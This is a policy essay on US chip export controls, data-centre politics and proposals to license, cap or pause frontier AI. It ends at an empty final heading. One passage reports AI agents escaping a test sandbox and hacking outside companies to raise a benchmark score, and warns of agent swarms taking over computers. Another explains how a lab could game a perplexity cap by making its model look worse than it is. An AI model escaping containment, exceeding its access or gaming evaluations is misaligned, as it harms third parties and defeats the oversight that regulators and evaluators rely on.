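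But if Beijing were only bargaining, it should have taken the H200s quickly once they were on offer, particularly as Congress was already trying to block them. Instead it waited, and then tried to keep most of them off the mainland. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres would also be an expensive bluff, because projects have to be redesigned around slower hardware and different software. The published results of Xi's visit included nothing on chips, though the two sides could have discussed them privately.

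The better explanation is that Beijing is rationing imports, letting in enough for its strongest AI companies to keep up and leaving the rest of the demand to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Any improvement in Washington's offer is a side benefit. If so, offering Blackwell chips would get Nvidia some sales to the best Chinese labs, the customers American hawks worry about most, but would not win back the wider market.

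### Which companies still have something to lose

The companies' exposure to China differs a great deal, and so does what they want from American rules.

| Company | Business in China | Pressure from Beijing | Main interest in US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 2% of revenue in the latest quarter | Summons, antitrust case, limits on buyers | Permission to sell stronger chips |
| Micron | Much of its server business gone, still sells for phones and cars | Ban in critical infrastructure | Limits on its Chinese competitors' tools |
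| Qualcomm | Close to half of revenue in fiscal 2024, mostly phone chips | Antitrust case opened in October 2025 | Avoiding retaliation |
| ASML | More than a third of sales in 2024 | Rare-earth rules that could reach its parts | Freedom to sell and service older machines |
| Applied Materials | More than a third of sales in fiscal 2024 | The same rare-earth rules | Equal limits on foreign competitors |

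The companies' behaviour mostly fits this pattern. Qualcomm joined the chipmakers' lobbying trip in July 2023, even though its main business is not AI chips for data centres. China opened a case against Qualcomm over its purchase of a small maker of car chips the day after announcing the October 2025 rare-earth rules. Micron's chief executive was not among the three who made the 2023 trip, which came two months after the Chinese ban. The toolmakers' positions on the MATCH Act also fit. ASML openly opposes it, and Applied Materials, which could gain or lose from it, has stayed quiet.

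China can restrain a company by threatening its sales there only while it still has some to lose. When Nvidia accepted congressional limits in November 2026, its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter included none from data-centre computing chips in China.

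## Who backs building more computing capacity, and what does that do to restrictions?

Chipmakers, cloud companies, AI labs, utilities, construction unions, investors, state governments and Gulf funds all gain when the United States builds more data centres. Their combined stake makes a cap on computing power hard to pass. It has done much less to stop export controls, because limiting chip sales to China doesn't stop anyone from building data centres in the United States. The main opponents of the construction are residents and electricity customers, and most of them seem to want protection from its local effects more than limits on AI.

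### From limiting supply to expanding it

The Biden administration wanted more computing power at home and tight limits on it abroad. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and the next day Biden signed an order to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump kept the domestic aim but preferred to sell chips to most countries rather than ration them.

On 21 January Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was one of the first investors. The money was private, but Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity.

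Elon Musk immediately said that the backers didn't have the money. By September 2025, OpenAI had announced sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so those sites would cost roughly $290 billion. OpenAI relies on partners for most of that money, and in August 2026 Nvidia had to guarantee the leases on an Ohio campus.

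The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, made more than 90 recommendations, including exempting some data centres from detailed environmental review and opening more federal land to them. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up federal permits for large projects, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private data centres. That October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for connecting users that need more than 20 megawatts to the grid. States and local utilities had mostly handled these connections.

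These measures don't address the usual obstacle, which is local approval. Most data centres are on private land subject to local zoning, so a faster federal permit doesn't help a developer whose county has refused a permit.

Another order that day created a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, with help from government lenders and diplomats. The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025. The packages must still comply with export controls, so a package for Malaysia could need a licence under the November 2026 chip rule.

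### What the AI labs asked for

The White House had invited comments on the plan early in 2025 and received more than 10,000. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent theirs in March.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power lines | All three | Adopted |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Backed more power but set no target |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
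| Government testing of models for security risks | Anthropic | Adopted, without making it compulsory |
| Stricter chip controls | Anthropic | Backed location checks and tighter controls on chipmaking tools, but no new limit on chips like the H20 |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | Adopted as the export programme |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Left out |

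The labs did best where they asked for something the administration already wanted. Trump was already promising more power plants before the comments arrived, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The chip requests are a better test of influence. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the H20 out of China, but about a week before the plan came out, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it there.

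### What each member gains

| Member | Gain | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Chip sales | A pause at home would hurt them more than most export limits |
| Hyperscalers | More capacity to use and rent out | They increasingly need other people's money |
| AI labs | Computing power for training and for customers | They depend on partners to build it |
| Utilities | Profit on new plants and power lines | Households may pay if the demand never arrives |
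| Construction unions | Well-paid work | The work ends when the building opens |
| Investors | Rent, interest and rising share prices | Few tenants, and chips that go out of date |
| State governments | Investment and local taxes | Costly tax breaks and angry voters |
| Gulf funds | Returns, and access to chips | Every shipment of chips needs American approval |

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion. Two-thirds of that, or about $5.5 billion, goes to chipmakers and other hardware suppliers for IT equipment, and the other $2.7 billion pays for land, buildings and power.

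Utilities have an unusually direct interest in new computing capacity, because regulators generally let them earn a set return on what they invest. If shareholders put up half the cost of a $1 billion power line and the allowed return is 10 per cent, the line earns them about $50 million in its first year.

Investors are the fastest-growing group of backers. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and were on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They now use leases, joint ventures and private loans to cover the difference. Pension funds and insurers that have never lobbied on AI could therefore lose money if the government stopped construction.

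State governments are the least reliable backers of new computing capacity. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted about 98 bills that would create or increase incentives among 308 data-centre bills from earlier years (32 per cent), compared with about 54 out of 473 in the 2026 legislative sessions (11 per cent). Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the drop is too large to be explained by how the bills were classified.

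### How much growth depends on data centres

The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. The figure is useful to anyone lobbying against restrictions. But Furman got it by subtracting one category of spending from the total, and much of that spending went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

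Furman's later estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), deals with that problem. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would differ without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP spent on American goods and work. In the model, the buildout also raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent.

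The stock market boom roughly doubles the effect, to 0.6 per cent, because people who feel richer spend more. If construction stopped and the AI share gains disappeared, growth in Furman's model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would hurt but would not be a recession. Furman stresses that this is one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

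Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its figures from around June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The estimate is based on industry employment trends, not a headcount, and the jobs are temporary. Building workers may have few alternatives, though. Furman finds that spending on other non-residential construction, excluding power projects, fell by 13 per cent in a year after adjusting for costs.

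For a politician considering a cap on computing power, these national averages matter less than who would bear the loss. Electricians in particular districts and the companies that hired them would lose work. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so a fall in their shares would lower the value of millions of retirement accounts. The cap's benefit, a lower chance of a future disaster, would be spread across everyone, so under Olson's theory its opponents have the advantage.

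Chip export limits don't cause the same losses as limits on domestic construction. A processor that Nvidia can't sell in China can go into a data centre in Ohio, and electricians there still get the work. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore back the GAIN AI Act while pressing for more construction alongside the rest of the growth coalition, which is divided over exports.

### Conditions attached and refused

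Builders need land, permits, power and export licences, and the government can ask for something in return for each. The Gulf agreements are the clearest example.

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners were to use the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it built at home. The Commerce Department then held back most of the export licences for chips for months. In November 2025 it allowed G42, the Emirati company building the campus, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips each, provided that both met security and reporting requirements.

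Each of those chips needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server rack's power, so 35,000 would use around 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the campus's first gigawatt. G42 will have to keep applying for more licences, which gives it some reason to meet the conditions. In a similar earlier deal, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

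Unlike the other conditions, the reciprocal investment does nothing for security and brings more money to American builders. Gulf money has also raised questions about motive. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that MGX had used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment announced two weeks before the Emirati chip deal. The newspaper found no evidence of an explicit exchange of one for the other.

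At home, the government has given up some of its chances to attach conditions to its support for new computing capacity. Biden's order on building data centers on federal land would have made developers pay the full cost of their projects, match their electricity use with new clean power, and help assess the national-security risks of models they developed there. Trump revoked it in July 2025. His replacement offers faster permits mainly on the basis of size, to projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, and has no requirements concerning the models. The CHIPS Act of 2022 was stricter, requiring companies that took federal money for American chip plants to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years.

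In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the idea, and David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. That protected taxpayers, but it also means the government has no loan agreement with OpenAI to which it could attach safety terms.

Most of the conditions companies have accepted at home concern electricity. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need, so that households wouldn't have to.

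### The revolt against data centres

The pledge did not calm voters. Half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home in October 2026, up from 28 per cent in January, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that Trump accused communities that blocked data centres of choosing poverty.

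On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected proposals to rezone land for data centres. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Such votes tend to happen where opponents have already organised, so the results probably overstate how hostile the average town is. But *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that bans passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote in several Ohio communities.

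State politicians had already begun to respond. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data-centre permits in June, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide pause on new hyperscale centres. By December, stricter legislation was on its way to her for signature, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

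Virginia matters more to the industry because it has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator there, has proposed halting local approvals and state permits for data centres for three years from July 2027 (Krishnan (2026), *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*). In Illinois, talks on a data-centre bill stalled in the autumn session, though lawmakers hoped to finish in the next one (Dougherty (2026), *Data center inaction*).

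Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Ruddock cautions that statewide races rarely turn on one issue. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices, which they had not held since 1996. This less famous result may be the one in the state that bears most directly on data centres.

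Some Republicans want restrictions too. Oklahoma state senator Kendal Sacchieri proposed a moratorium lasting until late 2029. In Congress, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let construction continue but require large data centres to supply their own power.

### Do the opponents want less AI?

Polling suggests that the American public mostly doesn't back building more data centres. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed them where they live. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that half of those opponents mentioned water, energy or other environmental effects, 22 per cent mentioned quality of life and about a fifth mentioned higher costs. Because the question was about local data centres, which invites local concerns, the poll alone can't show whether people oppose more computing capacity in general.

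Many supporters of Trump's MAGA movement evidently want AI development to continue but don't want a data centre near their homes. In a CNBC poll, nearly 55 per cent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 per cent wanted a pause. Only 29 per cent would support a data centre within ten miles of home, and 40 per cent would oppose one (Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026).

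YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that in August, 51 per cent of all Americans said new data centres were bad for the country and only 20 per cent said they were good. This suggests that opposition is not only about location, since people who just wanted the centres built elsewhere would have less reason to call them bad for the country.

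The ballot measures were almost entirely about land and money. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of hyperscale data centres who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees, and neither rule depends on what the computers are used for.

The national moratorium bill is much more ambitious. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders's office called the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

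The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws setting several conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and give affected communities a veto. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies.

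The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. No country is known to have such a set of laws, so the ban would probably cover Britain and Japan as well as China. That is far stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which exempted close allies.

When House Democrats called for the moratorium on 17 November, though, much of their case was about local problems. Chellie Pingree of Maine complained of high energy prices, a strained grid and dirty air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). The advocacy group Food & Water Watch hosted the event. Sponsors who fear AI need these allies, because rising energy bills sway more voters than the prospect of superintelligence does.

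Companies can try to separate the two groups by paying the local costs. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoria weakens if AI companies commit to covering electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. An extra $400 million for power lines and water treatment would add about 1 per cent to the cost of a $41 billion campus.

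A pause on building new data centres could let owners of existing ones charge higher rents, but the Sanders bill would also stop those owners from upgrading them, which gives them less reason to support it.

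## Could licensing, caps or a pause win political support?

Licensing the release of powerful models has the best chance of the three, because the Trump administration has already restricted two models even though no law requires a licence. A cap on training compute has fewer backers, partly because the labs now talk about limiting what models can do instead. A pause would need agreement from both Congress and China, and none of the leading American labs has asked for one.

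### A licence, a cap and a halt

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a model. It needs a training licence to start a run above a set size, and a release licence to let customers use the finished model. Under a release licence, the lab can still use a dangerous model internally, for example to help build the next one.

A compute cap forbids any training run above a set number of operations, however careful the developer is. A verified halt requires every developer to stop training more capable models and lets inspectors check that they have stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something close to a verified halt, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how their owners use them and ban research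 that leads towards superintelligence.

| | Licence | Compute cap | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law needed | Federal statute with a power to refuse | Federal statute that sets the ceiling | Treaty, plus laws in each country |
| Who must agree | Congress and the president | The same, and eventually other countries | The United States and China at least |
| Who loses most | Small labs and developers of open models | The leading labs, then their suppliers | Labs, chipmakers and their investors |
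| Enforcement | Fines and loss of the licence | Reports from labs and cloud companies, checks on large clusters | Chip tracking, inspections and sanctions |

Licensing puts developers of open models at a disadvantage because a regulator has reason to be stricter with a model that nobody can recall once it is released. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A ban on research is also legally harder to impose than a ban on training runs, because the First Amendment protects scientific publication.

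A fixed cap on computing power allows more capable models over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would achieve after two years what 8 × 10^26 would have achieved at the start. To hold models at the same level, officials would have to keep lowering the cap, to an eighth of its original size after two years, and ban runs that used to be legal.

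To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to find hidden clusters before they could finish a training run. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips like those in the first section's example would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 could do it in three weeks if someone connected them all. Enforcing a halt therefore depends on chip tracking that the United States doesn't yet require.

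### From Altman's licence to Altman's limits

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Six days later he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in a blog post that the labs could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improved each year.

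OpenAI then spent two years resisting much weaker rules. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. On 8 May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The political climate had changed by then, because Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look much closer. But licensing was also easier to support in 2023, when Congress was far from passing it.

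Anthropic never went as far as Altman had. Amodei (2026) explained this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by saying that safety advocates had asked for transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs because those "felt like all that was possible" while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. Anthropic also gave up little by making those requests, so they don't show how much it would have given up for a stronger rule.

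The labs began to talk differently about slowing or regulating AI before any accident had happened. In late 2025 OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by mid-July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published proposals for regulating frontier AI, within five weeks of one another.

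On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

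In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, citing the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among labs in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with China. He thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

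Amodei also noted that some coordination would be legally difficult without government help. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a judge might not accept a product's danger as a justification.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the admission that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly under the guidance of the leading company. The objection is stronger against a rule that makes every lab wait two weeks before using a new model, because the leader keeps its lead. It is weaker against a rule that makes every lab stop at the same level, since the others can catch up and the leader loses the most.

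Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. These delays are significant in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but they are short and Anthropic can end them whenever it likes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

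Altman and Brockman made their own proposal the same day, 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

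OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position, which gives the proposal some credibility. But Fortune (2026) reports that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is considered a driving force behind Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Brockman helps to fund. A lab that wanted binding limits could start by asking its executives to stop funding campaigns against the people who write such limits.

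### Perplexity as a ceiling

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the one that actually came next, and perplexity follows from the average loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, these are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that predicting the next fragment of text was, on average, about as uncertain as choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. Loss falls as models improve, so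 a cap on ability would set a minimum loss.

A cap based on perplexity would account for better algorithms, which a compute cap does not. One researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure. However, perplexity is harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI measures it on its own private code, whereas they can roughly estimate compute from the number of chips and how long the chips ran.

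In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But each lab uses different code, so their loss figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of ability and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan warned that a cap on loss alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

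Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress such a cap would not affect. Among 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore have slowed progress by about half, with a plausible range from a quarter to two-thirds. The real effect would probably be smaller, because these labs had no cap to work around, and under one they would move money and chips into whatever it didn't cover.

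Cheating is also easy in principle. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. Since labs would want a bad score on this test, unlike on most tests, an outside evaluator would have to notice that a lab had made its model look worse than it was.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The government also moved toward limits while the labs debated them. Trump had come to office promising to remove Biden's rules and win a race with China (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), but on 2 June 2026 he signed an order directing the security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies were then to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model counted as "covered" (Reddy, *A Voluntary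 Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government could get access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because an online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

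On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that officials had vetted. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a firm that analyses political risk.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Think tanks on both sides had already reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI confirmed its limited release, said the episode had borne out an earlier prediction of involuntary licensing. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The argument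 is that a company can hardly refuse a voluntary review when the reviewer has already shown that it can take a competitor's product off the market.

There is a good legal case against calling this licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the June order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that the president would have needed a statute to create a mandatory system, and that courts would quickly block one created without it. In Anthropic's case the government relied on a power over exports, which a court might not let it extend to American releases in general.

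The system also lacks most of what makes an ordinary licence useful: a known test, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to release it. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing.

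The government's approach is closer to an unpredictable veto than a licensing system. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer calls it the worst version of licensing and suspects that the government acted against Anthropic partly because of their dispute over military uses of Claude. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government with the power to hold up a lab's revenue can demand concessions, including over what its models may say. That danger is greatest when the criteria are secret.

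The episode still shows that an administration opposed to AI regulation was willing to stop a release when it feared cyberattacks, and that it suffered no obvious political damage. But the administration didn't need a vote in Congress, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a licensing bill could pass. It may make such a bill easier to pass, because a company that faces arbitrary vetoes has a reason to prefer written rules. Transformer notes that Anthropic already wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases.

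### The White House Accord

Trump chose a gentler approach after the summer's security failures. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can be fined for breaking it.

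The accord mentions possible future laws, and its signatories interpreted it differently from the outset. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies taking responsibility for safety themselves. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards to follow by 31 January 2027.

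Auditing could make licensing easier to introduce, since a regulator needs someone to examine the models. But it could also lead Congress to think the problem is under control. The accord does not limit training or model ability, so a company can comply fully and still train as large a model as it can afford.

### What voters want and what they vote on

Polls have shown majorities for slower AI development since 2023. The exact numbers depend on the choices that pollsters offer.

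| Date and sample | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, 2,444 US adults (Rethink Priorities) | Support or oppose a pause on AI research, with a neutral option | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| July 2023, 1,001 US voters (AI Policy Institute and YouGov) | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| April to May 2025, 3,128 US adults (Gallup and SCSP) | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop quickly even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
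| September to October 2025, 2,000 US adults (Future of Life Institute) | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |

In YouGov's own polling in spring 2023, 58 to 61 per cent of respondents favoured a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found less support at about the same time, probably in part because a fifth of its respondents chose the neutral option. Many people evidently lean towards a pause without holding a firm view.

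The last two results don't measure support for a halt. Someone can want safety rules, or proof of safety before a company builds superhuman AI, and still be happy for today's labs to keep working. Two of the pollsters, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, also campaign for limits on AI. When CNBC's more recent poll gave Trump's MAGA supporters a direct choice, about twice as many wanted development to continue as wanted a pause.

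Public support for a policy is also a poor guide to whether it will change votes. Through 2025, hardly anyone mentioned AI when Gallup asked Americans each month to name the country's most important problem. Voters cared more by the November 2026 midterms, but much of their anger was about data centres and electricity bills. A senator would have risked less by ignoring a 70 per cent majority for slowing AI than by ignoring a smaller group furious about its bills.

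### The statement, the bills and the lawsuit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden. The list shows that the idea can win support across party lines. The statement was easier to agree on because it left open which training runs would be banned, who would enforce the ban and how China would be included.

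Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body in September 2023. Their more modest Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, and fined those that refused at least $1 million a day. The bill did not clearly require developers to pass the tests. It is not known to have reached a vote in the full Senate.

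Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centres is closer to a halt than either of those proposals, but it started with only a handful of House sponsors.

Others have turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

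A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, but one judge would have to stop an industry under a law about business conduct. Most judges would probably prefer a narrower remedy or leave the matter to legislators. The suit could also make companies less candid about risk. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and company lawyers may advise against such warnings if plaintiffs can use them.

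### Rivalry, money and time

People who think these regimes are impossible usually begin by arguing that if American labs stop and Chinese labs don't, the United States gives up its lead and gains little safety. Amodei himself makes this argument. The American government has also rejected the kind of institution that a halt would need. At a summit in India in February 2026, it promoted "AI sovereignty" over global governance (The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Later in the year all the G20 members, including China, endorsed American-backed principles that discourage new regulatory agencies, which suggests that the two governments currently find it easier to agree on fewer rules than on more.

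Rivalry with China is a weaker argument against licensing. If the American lead is longer than a month, a regulator could delay one dangerous release by a month without letting China overtake the United States. Amodei's plan relies on this reasoning and combines a slowdown at home with strict chip controls to preserve the lead.

The money at stake has grown since 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft prospectus described how its valuation could exceed $2 trillion. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Those valuations depend on expectations of much better models, so a cap would hurt shareholders even if the labs could keep selling everything they sell now.

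Another problem is that Congress can take years to pass a law, and Amodei expects AI to change beyond recognition in less time than that. A law that capped training compute at a fixed level might take effect after better algorithms had already made the cap irrelevant.

### What a shock can change

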